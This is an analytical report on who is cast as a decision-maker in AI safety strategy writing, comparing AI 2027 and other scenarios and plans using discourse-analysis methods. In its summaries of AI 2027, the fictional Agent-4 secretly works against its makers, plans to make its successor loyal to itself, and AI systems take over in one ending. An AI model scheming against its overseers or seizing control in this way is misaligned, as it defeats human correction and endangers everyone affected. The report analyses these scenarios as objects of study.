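# Who counts as a decision-maker in AI safety strategy writing

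## What AI safety strategy writing is and who appears in it

AI safety strategy writing consists of scenarios, plans, draft agreements and exercises that describe how advanced AI may arrive and what someone should do about it. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some of these texts are stories with footnotes and others are written like treaties, and their writers disagree about most of what ought to happen. But all the writers have to include companies, governments and people in the futures they describe, so they have to settle who makes the decisions and who lives with the results. An actor's casting is the role it has in a text, whether or not the writer chose that role deliberately.

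The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, probably the most widely read scenario of its kind, gives an example. By October 2027, researchers at a fictional American company called OpenBrain have found signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials hears the case for shutting it off. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and everything afterwards follows from that vote. The American public, which has learned about Agent-4 from a newspaper, is angry, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Their anger adds to the pressure on the White House, which then sets up the committee, but nobody offers the public a choice.

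### Who writes it and who reads it

The writers are mostly forecasters, think-tank researchers and former employees of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and occasionally government offices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, then left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote *AI 2027* with a champion forecaster, a former AI safety researcher, a Harvard student and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it readable. AI systems have also begun to write in the genre. Three language models did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,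 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

AI safety strategy writers form a small circle. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo as one of its models, exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team, and joined a study group whose members criticise each other's drafts. Sarma and colleagues also thank Kokotajlo for comments. None of this is improper, and the feedback presumably improves the texts. But because of these ties, when several scenarios show the same few actors making the decisions, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

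Most of these writers hope to reach people in power, and some have. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that it drew attention from AI researchers and the media. It is less clear whether officials can do much with such texts. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on a forum used by many regular readers of the genre, had always struggled to see whom the texts were for, and suspected that much of the latest one was too strange to persuade politicians. Ordinary readers are seldom asked for their views, but for the UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, officials commissioned a public engagement exercise to find out what people thought of the scenarios.

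### From Bostrom's book to the plans of 2026

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) established many of the terms of the debate. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would happen if a single project got so far ahead of its rivals that it could control the world's future. The actors in the book are therefore abstract: projects, their sponsors, and rival states. Later research agendas included Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which turned such worries into questions for social scientists. These works discussed general categories more than dated events.

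Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, instead described the future year by year. The AI Futures Project credits it with anticipating chain-of-thought reasoning (models working through intermediate steps in text), sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record made year-by-year narratives respectable, and the Centre for Future Generations lists the scenario as an inspiration alongside the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use.

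Most of the evidence on who appears as a decision-maker comes from nine texts written since 2024. Three are scenarios. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April. *Advanced AI*, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Centre for Future Generations and published that July, describes five contrasting futures. The third, *Europe 2031*, moves the setting to Europe.

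Two more works combine forecasting and advocacy. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicts superintelligence within the decade and says he wants the American government to take charge of building it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), usually known as Plan A, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040. Its six authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", the reverse of the disclaimer in *AI 2027*.

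The remaining four are plans or proposals. *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and co-authors, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for a couple of decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a strategy that relies on deterrence between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit, is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a policy report centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind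 it, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and academics from Brazil, Russia and Germany.

The nine texts were chosen first for influence, then for range, both of origin and of recommendation (from building first to not building at all). The selection leans heavily towards English and towards famous texts. A trade union's position on automation or a Portuguese strategy memo circulating inside a ministry had little chance of being included. Selecting for fame may also favour texts that give the US government a large role, since a text that spreads because a vice president reads it is likely to be one of them. The nine are therefore a fair guide to the influential end of the genre and a poorer guide to the rest, where decisions may well lie with more people and institutions.

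### The actors

Frontier labs come first because they build the most consequential AI systems in most of these futures. Their staff need a separate entry because employees and executives can have different aims. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower's leak brings Agent-4 to public attention, and employee protests dissuade the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive.

The US government may appear as one actor or as a President, agencies and a Congress in conflict. China more often appears as a single actor, with the party leadership and a national champion company moving together. Middle powers are other states with some means to influence AI, such as chip-making equipment, capital, talent or a large market. The standard example is the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational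 Advanced AI Development* (2025) uses the term "bridge powers" instead and argues that a partnership of them could build its own frontier models. Most countries have no such assets. The World Internet Conference cites a United Nations count in which 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

Two other groups are publics, who appear as voters, protesters or poll respondents, and workers, whose jobs AI may change or remove. The groups overlap almost entirely, but a writer can include one and forget the other, and they have different ways of pushing back. The method used to build a scenario can also exclude them. The Centre for Future Generations considered 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and built its stories around nine, including escalating rivalry between the US and China. It left out public backlash because it was too far back in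 the chain of causes, and job loss because it seemed to be a consequence of what AI systems can do.

The final group is AI systems themselves. Several of these texts portray them as planning and choosing, whereas in older discussions of technology policy they would count as objects. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's design for its own successor drives the plot as much as anything a human does.

The field's own maps are wider than its best-known stories. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) defines key actors as those whose decisions significantly shape what comes of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting the decisions of others. The second half of that definition is generous: a protest movement that builds nothing and regulates nothing could qualify. Maas sorts the candidates into seven groups:

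- AI developers
- suppliers of cloud computing and chip hardware
- industry and academic bodies
- states and their agencies
- standard-setting organisations
- international organisations
- public, civil society and media actors

Maas's review has a heading for publics, but the entries under it are narrower, such as Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, open-source investigators like Bellingcat, the mass media, Hollywood and widely read authors. Voters have no entry, and neither do workers in general, although Maas mentions lab employees and employee activists among the people who shape company policy. These omissions are odd because, in the review's history section, Maas credits protest with a part in nuclear test bans and in Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops. The most likely explanation is that Maas was cataloguing what others had written. Maas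 says so, and notes that an item without sources suggests a gap in the literature.

### Five roles and an addressee

Texts as different as a thriller and a treaty are easier to compare using a small set of roles that apply to both. Five roles are enough for most purposes.

- A *decision-maker* chooses between options, and the choice changes the outcome. The committee that votes on Agent-4 is one.
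- A *constraint* is an actor whose reaction limits what decision-makers can do, but who does not choose a course of its own. Before the leak in *AI 2027*, the White House knows that AI is unpopular and placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance while it presses on.
- An *instrument* carries out another actor's decision, as the Chinese spies do when party leaders order them to steal one of OpenBrain's models.
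- An *affected party* gains or suffers from events without changing them. Junior software engineers, whose job market is in turmoil by late 2026 in the same story, are a typical case.
- An actor is *absent* if the text does not mention it, or mentions it only inside a larger group. A plan that promises to protect "humanity" and never refers to Bolivia or its people leaves Bolivia absent.

These are facts about a text, not judgments of its writer. A scenario in which workers only suffer may be a sincere and even correct forecast of how little power they will have. An actor's role can also change within a text. In *AI 2027*, the US government is little more than OpenBrain's customer and protector for months before it takes seats on the committee.

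The addressee is the actor a recommendation is meant for, who is often but not always the decision-maker. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible worlds against which officials can test policies, so its stories leave out policy intervention. Policymakers are the whole intended audience but do nothing in the plot. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues direct their first three recommendations mainly at US government policymakers, but that doesn't tell us who shapes events in the scenarios they review.

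A group can also be asked to do very little. The World Internet Conference calls civil society and the public "essential oversight forces", but it asks the public to give feedback, take part in discussions and monitor how policies work out, and leaves writing the laws to governments. Both the public and governments are addressees, but only governments have an obvious decision to make.

No published study appears to code this whole body of writing actor by actor, so the roles assigned to actors in the nine texts are this report's own readings, and a careful reader could dispute some of them. The hardest distinction will be between a constraint and a decision-maker. In *AI 2027*, Congress chooses to subpoena officials and executives after the leak, but nothing in the story indicates that the subpoenas change what the committee decides, so Congress is a constraint at most. The whistleblower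 holds no office and appears in only one scene, but counts as a decision-maker under the same definition because the choice to leak changes the course of events.

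## How agency in a text is measured, and what earlier studies found

Linguists, policy scholars and computer scientists have also had to judge who acts in newspapers, film scripts and government documents. Three methods that make these judgements easier to check are the social-actor analysis that Theo van Leeuwen set out in *The representation of social actors* (1996), the Narrative Policy Framework, and connotation frames, which attach scores to verbs. Most people who use these methods want to know how a writer portrays somebody. With strategy writing, it also matters whether the portrayed actor's choice affects what happens, and all three methods can mislead about that.

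An invented passage will do for trying them out:

> Protesters fill the capital. The president signs an order. Workers lose their jobs.

### Van Leeuwen's social actors

Van Leeuwen first sorts people by their part in the events a text describes, then looks at the grammar. A writer *activates* actors by showing them doing something, and *passivates* them by showing others acting on them. *Aggregated* actors appear as a quantity. For example, the chapter's main example, a 1990 feature article on immigration from the *Sydney Morning Herald*, reports that forty per cent of Australians come from overseas or have a parent who does. Writers leave other actors out entirely.

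An analysis of agency has to put meaning before grammar, because the grammatical subject is often not the one who acts. In the same article, people of Asian descent "received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours and co-workers". They are the subject of "received", but the neighbours and co-workers did the snubbing.

Writers can leave an actor out more or less thoroughly. In *backgrounding*, the writer mentions the actor elsewhere in the text, so a reader can work out who was involved. In *suppression*, the writer mentions the activity but never the actor. The Sydney article reports opinion surveys without naming who carried them out, which, as van Leeuwen points out, makes the results harder to contest. The most thorough kind of omission removes both the actor and the activity, and a coder can detect it only by comparing texts. Van Leeuwen found no fathers in texts for teachers about starting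 school, while many children's stories included one, even if he appeared only at breakfast. Similarly, a plan that never mentions Bolivia can look complete until someone compares it with one that does. A coder therefore needs a list of possible actors from outside the text, such as the seven groups in Maas's literature review.

In the invented passage, the protesters and the president are both activated. The workers are passivated, even though they are the subject of "lose". The method is most useful for identifying where a text leaves out an actor. Somebody dismissed those workers, but we can't tell from the passage whether it was a private employer, a government agency or a manager. Strategy texts in which "jobs disappear" leave out the actor in the same way.

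Activation is also a matter of degree. *Representation of immigrants and other social actors in a local Missouri newspaper* examines reports of a raid that led to the deportation of six men. The reports name the police chief and the city administrator and make them the grammatical agents. Because this analysis can be slow by hand, Kamasa and Tomczak-Boczko, in *Van Leeuwen's Social Actors Network*, turn the categories into search queries for large collections of text, and demonstrate them on Polish press coverage of people crossing the country's eastern borders. But a search for activated actors still looks for people doing things, so it would find the protesters whether or not anyone in power noticed them.

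### Heroes, villains and victims

Scholars who use the Narrative Policy Framework read a text about a contested issue as a story with characters. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (Das, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines heroes as those who drive positive outcomes, threats (the framework's villains) as those who create conflict or harm, and victims as those who suffer the consequences. The same group can have opposite roles in different stories. In one of the paper's examples, immigrants are victims and law enforcement is the threat, and in another, immigrants are the threat and law enforcement is the hero.

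Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, had annotators apply the framework by hand to 100 American news articles on climate change from 2017 to 2019. For each article, the annotators listed candidates for the three roles, kept at most one main character for each role, and replaced the character's name with a general category such as science experts or environmental activists. They then identified which role the article focused on, because an article praising activists for standing up to a government has a different message from one blaming the government, even if the characters are the same. They also noted whether the characters were promoting or obstructing the conflict or its resolution.

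The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for heroes, 0.67 for villains and 0.81 for victims (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). When they chose directly among 16 ready-made story types, they agreed 37% of the time. When they coded the parts separately and let the combination determine the story type, agreement rose to 63%, and the work went faster. Coding the five roles in parts would probably help too, because "Does this actor choose?" and "Does the choice change the outcome?" are easier to answer consistently than "Is this a constraint or a decision-maker?"

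The framework can't assign roles in the invented passage until somebody supplies a point of view. A union newspaper would presumably cast the protesters as heroes, the president as the villain and the workers as victims. A business weekly that liked the order might make the president the hero and the protesters the villains, and give the workers no role. Yet the two papers could agree completely about who caused what. "Victim" is close to "affected party", but "hero" and "villain" are judgments of conduct, and a hero can fail without changing anything. The note on conflict and resolution records which way a character is pushing, but not whether the character has any effect.

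### Scoring the verbs

Connotation frames describe what verbs imply about people. Someone who "waits", for example, seems to have less agency than someone who "determines". *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) counts a subject as having high agency if the verb makes them seem powerful, decisive and able to push their own story forward. Power is a relation between two parties. "He implored the tribunal" implies that the tribunal has power over him, while "he demanded" would imply the reverse. Three crowdworkers labelled each verb, with about 2,000 verbs labelled for agency and 1,700 for power. The verbs appeared in sentences such as "X rescued Y", so that names and genders would not influence the labels.

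Antoniak and colleagues (2023), in *Riveter*, built a tool that applies such word lists to whole collections of text. It works in five steps:

1. Find the people and groups in the text, and link the different expressions for each one ("the president", "she").
2. Parse every sentence to find the verb, its subject and its object.
3. Look up the verb's scores, which are +1, 0 or -1.
4. Transfer the scores from the verb to the subject and object.
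5. Average each entity's scores over all its verbs.

Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, write the transfer as equations. If a verb *v* has agency score *a(v)* and power score *p(v)*, then:

- agency of the subject = *a(v)*
- power of the subject = *p(v)*
- power of the object = -*p(v)*

"Implore" has a power score of -1, so the man who implores gets -1 and the tribunal gets +1.

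In the invented passage, if we give "fill" and "sign" illustrative agency scores of +1 and "lose" a score of -1, the protesters and the president both get +1 and the workers get -1. The workers' score looks reasonable, but the other two look odd. If we add a sentence in which the protesters wait for a reply, and "wait" scores -1, their average drops to 0, the same as that of an actor with only neutral verbs, although nothing else in the story has changed. The power scores are worse, because they measure the protesters' power over a capital and the president's power over a sheet of paper, not the power relation between the protesters and the president.

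The crowdworkers who labelled the word list also agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha, again, of 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Sap and colleagues reply that annotators seldom contradicted each other outright, and that agreement rises to 96% and 94% if a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme. This is a fair defence for large samples, where small errors average out, but a weaker one for a single sentence in a plan. The list is also skewed, with 78.1% of its verbs implying positive agency and 10.6% negative, so an actor who was the subject of verbs drawn at random from it would average about +0.68. A high score may therefore mean little more than that the writer often made the actor the subject of the sentence.

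The existing lists also contained fewer than 30% of the verbs in the news articles that Field and colleagues studied. What some verbs imply about their subject depends on context. For example, "deserves" portrays its subject very differently in "the hero deserves a title" and "the boy deserves punishment". Field and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict scores from context instead. The word "should" is a problem for scoring strategy writing, because the basic equations don't distinguish "Congress bans" from "Congress should ban". A plan full of advice to a legislature that never acts could give that legislature a very high score.

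Even so, the method has produced results that would have been hard to establish by close reading. Across 772 film scripts, Sap and colleagues found that screenwriters gave male characters more agency than female ones, after allowing for how much the characters spoke. Field and colleagues applied their version to 27,602 articles on the #MeToo movement and found that journalists wrote sympathetically about women who reported harassment but often portrayed them with little power or agency. The second finding is relevant to how strategy writers treat workers, since a writer can be sympathetic to people without giving them any agency.

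*A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) draws on psychology to distinguish between agency as the ability to feel, to think and hold beliefs, and to affect one's surroundings. A public that fears AI and holds firm opinions about it has the first two kinds of agency, and a scenario writer can describe both at length without giving the public any influence over what happens.

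Verb scores are probably most reliable for comparing texts. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) applied the *Riveter* method to accounts of 158 wars in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. Editions from language communities that had taken part in a war portrayed the two sides differently, with some making their own side look stronger and others making it look weaker. Accounts from communities that had not taken part were much alike. Because all the editors were describing the same wars, differences in score could reasonably count as differences in portrayal. Strategy writers, however, each invent their own future, so if China scores lower in one scenario than in another, the reason may be that it does less in that scenario.

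### The deletion test

The invented protesters look like agents on grammar alone, and the union newspaper also presents them as heroes. To test whether they matter, a coder can write down the outcome in one sentence, remove them from the text, and ask whether the outcome would be different, given what the writer says about causes. Here the outcome is that the order takes effect. If the president had already decided to sign, the order takes effect without the protesters, so they fail the test. The workers fail too, because the order also takes effect without them. The president passes, because without a president there is no order. For this test, the coder removes the office of president, since otherwise a vice president could step in and sign.

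The outcome can't be worded as something that happens to the actor being tested. If the coder had written "workers lose their jobs", deleting the workers would have removed the outcome, and by the same logic every victim would pass the test.

The test separates actors who change the outcome from those who don't. Actors who pass may be decision-makers, constraints or instruments, so the coder then has to look at how each one changes the outcome. A clerk who publishes the president's order in the official gazette may be indispensable to it, but is an instrument because the clerk carries out someone else's decision. A crowd whose anger makes the president sign a weaker version may also pass. It is a constraint if the writer mentions only its anger, but has a claim to be a decision-maker if the writer shows its leaders choosing between a march and a strike, with different results.

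Two cases cause problems for the test. The first is an outcome with more causes than it needs. Suppose that either the protest or a stock market crash would have been enough to make the president sign the order. If only one is deleted, the president still signs, so each fails the test even though together they caused the signing. The sensible remedy is to delete them together as well as one at a time.

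The other, more common one is that the writer hasn't said. The three sentences don't show whether the president would have signed without the protest. Order in a paragraph isn't evidence of cause, though most readers will feel that the protest played a part because it comes first. A coder who can't find a stated or clearly implied reason should record the role as unclear. Some results will look untidy, but that is better than attributing a causal theory to the writer that isn't in the text.

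### Separate coding and agreement between coders

Strategy texts usually contain a story about what will happen and advice about what to do. The advice may or may not be addressed to the actors who make the decisions in the story. To find out, a study has to identify the actors' roles from the story alone and the addressees from the recommendations alone.

An invented example shows how reading a text's story and recommendations together can create a false connection between them. Eight of ten texts address recommendations to the US government. A coder who reads only the stories finds that the government is a decision-maker in five of the ten. Four of those five texts address recommendations to it, but so do four of the other five, so its role in the story has no connection with the advice. A second coder reads the full texts and, influenced by the recommendations, calls the government a decision-maker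 in the eight texts that address it and not in the other two. The role and the advice now match perfectly, but only because the coder used the advice to assign the role.

Ideally, one person would code the stories with the recommendations removed, and another would code the recommendations alone. This is practical for a scenario that ends with a policy section, but harder for a draft agreement such as MIRI's, which is nearly all recommendation. There the coder has to rely on the draft's account of what would happen without an agreement, and any match between roles and addressees deserves less weight.

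With two coders working on the same material, it becomes possible to ask how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people labelling at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort the same 20 actors, and each labels nine as decision-makers, seven as affected parties, three as constraints and one as an instrument. They agree on 16 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, the probability that both labelled a given actor a decision-maker would be 0.45 × 0.45, the probability that both labelled it an affected party would be 0.35 × 0.35, and so on. The four probabilities add up to a chance agreement of 0.35. Kappa is then (0.80 - 0.35) / (1 - 0.35), or 0.69, which means the coders achieved about 69%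 of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa falls when one label dominates. If almost every actor in a text is an affected party, chance agreement might be 0.70, and the same observed 0.80 gives a kappa of only 0.33. Strategy texts with one or two decision-makers and a long list of bystanders will tend to have this problem. Coders can also have a high kappa and still be wrong. For example, two people who both assume that protests never change policy will agree very well about protesters. The roles in the nine texts come from a single reading, so they have no kappa, and a sceptical reader can best check them by looking up the events behind each role and running the deletion test again.

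### Three manifestos

The closest earlier studies rely on Sheila Jasanoff's concept of the sociotechnical imaginary rather than on any of these schemes. Jasanoff defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. A national nuclear programme with ministers and budgets behind it might qualify, but one futurist's private vision would not. The concept is relevant to casting because a vision of how to reach a desired future usually includes an idea of who will bring it about.

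Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three camps in the debate about AI risk, using one text for each. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents those who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The third text is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev read each text for its vision of the future, its picture of society, its view of science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human action.

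The three texts treat quite different people as able to act. MIRI's text places its hope in governments that coordinate internationally to halt or strictly control development. It describes the AI labs as not serious enough about the problem and the broader population as exposed to whatever follows. If things go wrong, in its account, the AI systems end up holding the power. In Andreessen's text, the people who act are entrepreneurs and engineers, and regulators mostly get in their way. DAIR gives the leading role to communities that technology has harmed or ignored, who help choose the research questions, are paid for taking part, and can refuse to have a system built.

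Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they treat AI's course as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. That exception weakens the claim. A writer who says that disaster will follow unless governments act gives governments about as much agency as anyone can have, because the outcome depends on what they do. It seems more accurate to say that each text has a fixed default and a short list of people who could alter it. On that reading, the three texts differ in who is on the list, which is the more interesting finding.

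One text per camp is enough to show that a position exists and is coherent. It can also refute a sweeping claim, as DAIR's text refutes the claim that writers on AI's dangers never give communities a say. But it can't show what is typical of a camp. With only three texts, we can't tell whether MIRI differs from DAIR more than two MIRI documents differ from each other, and MIRI's draft agreement, which sets out duties for named states, is very different from *The Problem*.

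Some of the apparent disagreement between camps about who matters may also reflect genre. DAIR's text is about how to conduct research, so it naturally says a good deal about the people who take part, whereas MIRI's is a warning about a global danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev rightly describe their work as a snapshot, and they report no measure of agreement between coders.

### Two chief executives' essays

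*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) deals with the genre problem by comparing two essays of the same genre, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024, about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, about 10,000 words). Altman and Amodei are chief executives of frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and both wrote for the general public about the good that AI could do.

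Barkett finds the same four moves in both. The writer denies wanting to be a prophet, then makes prophecies. The writer presents powerful AI as the next stage of human history rather than as the result of choices by particular companies and investors. The writer concedes that there are risks but never changes the forecast because of them. Finally, the writer presents the company as indispensable to the future but not as a business with competitors and shareholders.

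Several of these moves leave actors out, and they show that grammar is a poor guide to these omissions. Altman sums up the research behind current AI as "deep learning worked". The sentence is active, with deep learning as its subject, though Barkett calls it a passive construction. It omits everyone who chose to fund and build deep learning, and van Leeuwen's category of suppression describes that omission better than any grammatical label. The "we" in both essays has a similar effect, since its meaning shifts between humanity and the company without any signal.

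The world's poor have the most to gain from these futures. Amodei imagines growth that could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade, and Altman wants to put AI into as many hands as possible. Barkett argues that in both essays poor people receive other people's generosity but don't help decide what AI should be or which risks are worth taking. The deletion test supports this. If sub-Saharan Africa were removed from Amodei's essay, the technology would still arrive at the same time and from the same companies. The case for welcoming it would be much weaker, though, so a group can be an affected party and still be important to the argument.

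Workers also get little attention. Altman gives job losses one paragraph and compares worried readers to a lamplighter who can't picture the prosperity to come. In Barkett's reading, Amodei's essay presents governments mainly as military and geopolitical instruments.

Barkett's larger claim is that the essays are alike because of the position the two companies occupy, since competitors with different attitudes to risk had good reason to sound different. This is plausible but hard to establish from two essays, with no comparison case of a similarly placed company whose leader wrote something else. The writers could also have influenced each other, or both could have written what investors and regulators like to hear, and Barkett accepts that either may be part of the explanation. The choice of essays also matters. Amodei begins his by explaining why he and his company had until then concentrated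 on AI's risks and said little about its benefits. Because he presents the essay as a departure from habit, it is not the best guide to the roles he usually gives people.

Neither Barkett nor Oldenburg and Papyshev measured how readers responded. Barkett treats the essays only as attempts to establish an imaginary, because a vision is not "collectively held" until other people hold it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such stories persuade anyone.

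### National strategies

Studies of government strategies use larger samples. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, examines policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise the results, all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive, and conclude that the uncertainty calls for leadership and policy. Their cultural, political and economic aims differ. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in, in which the need to earn returns on investments and keep promises makes a future harder to avoid once a government has declared it inevitable.

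If a government strategy presents AI as inevitable, nobody in it decides whether to have AI, and the government writing it decides only how to prepare. The writer can then describe citizens as people to train, protect or reassure without explaining why nobody asked them whether to have AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev think the same way of thinking shapes policy in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and Russia, although they call their survey brief and selective, and leave open how such ideas reach officials.

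Two other studies look at the public. Christopher Wilson's *Public Engagement and AI* (2022) is a content analysis of the role that 16 national strategies set out for the public. Susan Aaronson and Adam Zable's *Missing Persons* (2023) examines whether officials in 68 countries and the European Union consulted citizens while preparing their strategies. It concludes that policymakers were missing a chance to build trust by not involving a broader range of people.

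Sixteen strategies are a much better basis for generalising than one manifesto per camp. The two studies also differ in their evidence, since Wilson examined what governments wrote, while Aaronson and Zable examined what governments did, which can easily differ. Officials may draft a strategy in private that promises the public a large role, or consult widely and then publish one that hardly mentions citizens. The political scientist Onur Bakiner (2023) studied people outside government in their own words by analysing 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Different groups framed their concerns differently, and they disagreed with lawmakers about what the law should do.

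Scenario writing has the same gap between text and process. Officials asked members of the public what they thought of Britain's AI 2030 scenarios, but someone who coded only the stories would not learn this.

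## Who makes the decisions in published scenarios

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders show the US government their latest model early in 2027. The company wants to stay on good terms with the White House and its agencies, which *AI 2027* calls "basically the only actor that can stop them". That description excludes Congress, the courts, voters, rival companies and foreign governments, and the plot is mostly consistent with it. Other scenarios include more decision-makers. The number seems to depend partly on how fast the writers expect AI to improve, but more on whether they think anyone outside the leading company can refuse it something.

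### The turning points of *AI 2027*

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Before that, its main decisions are these:

1. Late 2025: OpenBrain's leaders concentrate on models that can speed up AI research. Within months, their algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help.
2. Mid-2026: China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits the country to AI. He begins merging its best researchers into a collective led by the company DeepCent.
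3. January 2027: OpenBrain keeps its next model, Agent-2, off the market. Only the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.
4. February 2027: The President considers nationalising OpenBrain but follows the advice of tech industry leaders and holds off. Chinese leaders order the theft of Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage.
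5. July 2027: OpenBrain releases a cheap model, Agent-3-mini. Rival companies push for immediate regulation, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.
6. August 2027: The White House decides to concentrate on winning the race. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty lead nowhere.
7. September 2027: Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind and they keep it running.
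8. October 2027: A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up the Oversight Committee, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

Probably no more than a few dozen people and one AI system make all these choices. The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so whether humanity survives or goes extinct depends on two members changing sides.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. In that ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. In November 2027 the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President makes the last important human choice in that ending when he sides with OpenBrain's leaders, who ask him why he would stop when he is winning.

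The slowdown ending, written later, is the writers' best guess at how humans might stay in control, and in it people keep making decisions for longer. OpenBrain's staff lock the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Several dozen outside researchers join the project, question isolated copies, catch them contradicting each other, and collect enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to close the five leading rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In February 2028 a new model, Safer-3, sets out three strategies towards China (hold back, race hard or make a deal), and the President chooses to race.

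### What the public and workers change

Applying the deletion test requires knowing the outcome of each ending. In the race ending, AI systems take control of the world. In the slowdown ending, a small American committee controls the most powerful AI systems, and the United States ends up as the leading power.

In *AI 2027*, the public first appears in late 2026, when 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, to no effect. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, but the company carries on as before. The public has more influence on smaller outcomes, since without its hostility the White House would have little reason to offer job training and unemployment insurance. These concessions don't affect the race between the US and China. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog, says both countries pursue full automation "over public objections".

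It is hard to tell how much the October backlash influences decisions in *AI 2027*. The White House was already nervous before the leak, and the scenario gives it three motives for tightening control, all of them hard to separate from public anger. Agent-4 may be working against its makers, OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and there are ordinary worries such as job loss. In the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* attributes the committee's vote to "immense public pressure" and the committee's own fears about Agent-4, but in the race ending the committee votes the other way after the same backlash.

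The public fails the test in the race ending but may well pass it in the slowdown ending. If public pressure moved even one of the six members who voted to slow down, the vote would have been a tie without it. But the members' own fears might have been enough, and the scenario doesn't specify what swayed them. "Constraint" is the right label for the public because no individual member of the public chooses between courses of action with different results.

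The whistleblower's influence also depends on the ending. Without the leak there would probably be no committee and no vote to slow down. In the race ending, however, the leak changes only who makes the decision, and OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 as before. The company's employees have a little more influence, since their protests save the job of the chief executive, who then proposes the compromise that would let OpenBrain proceed at almost full speed.

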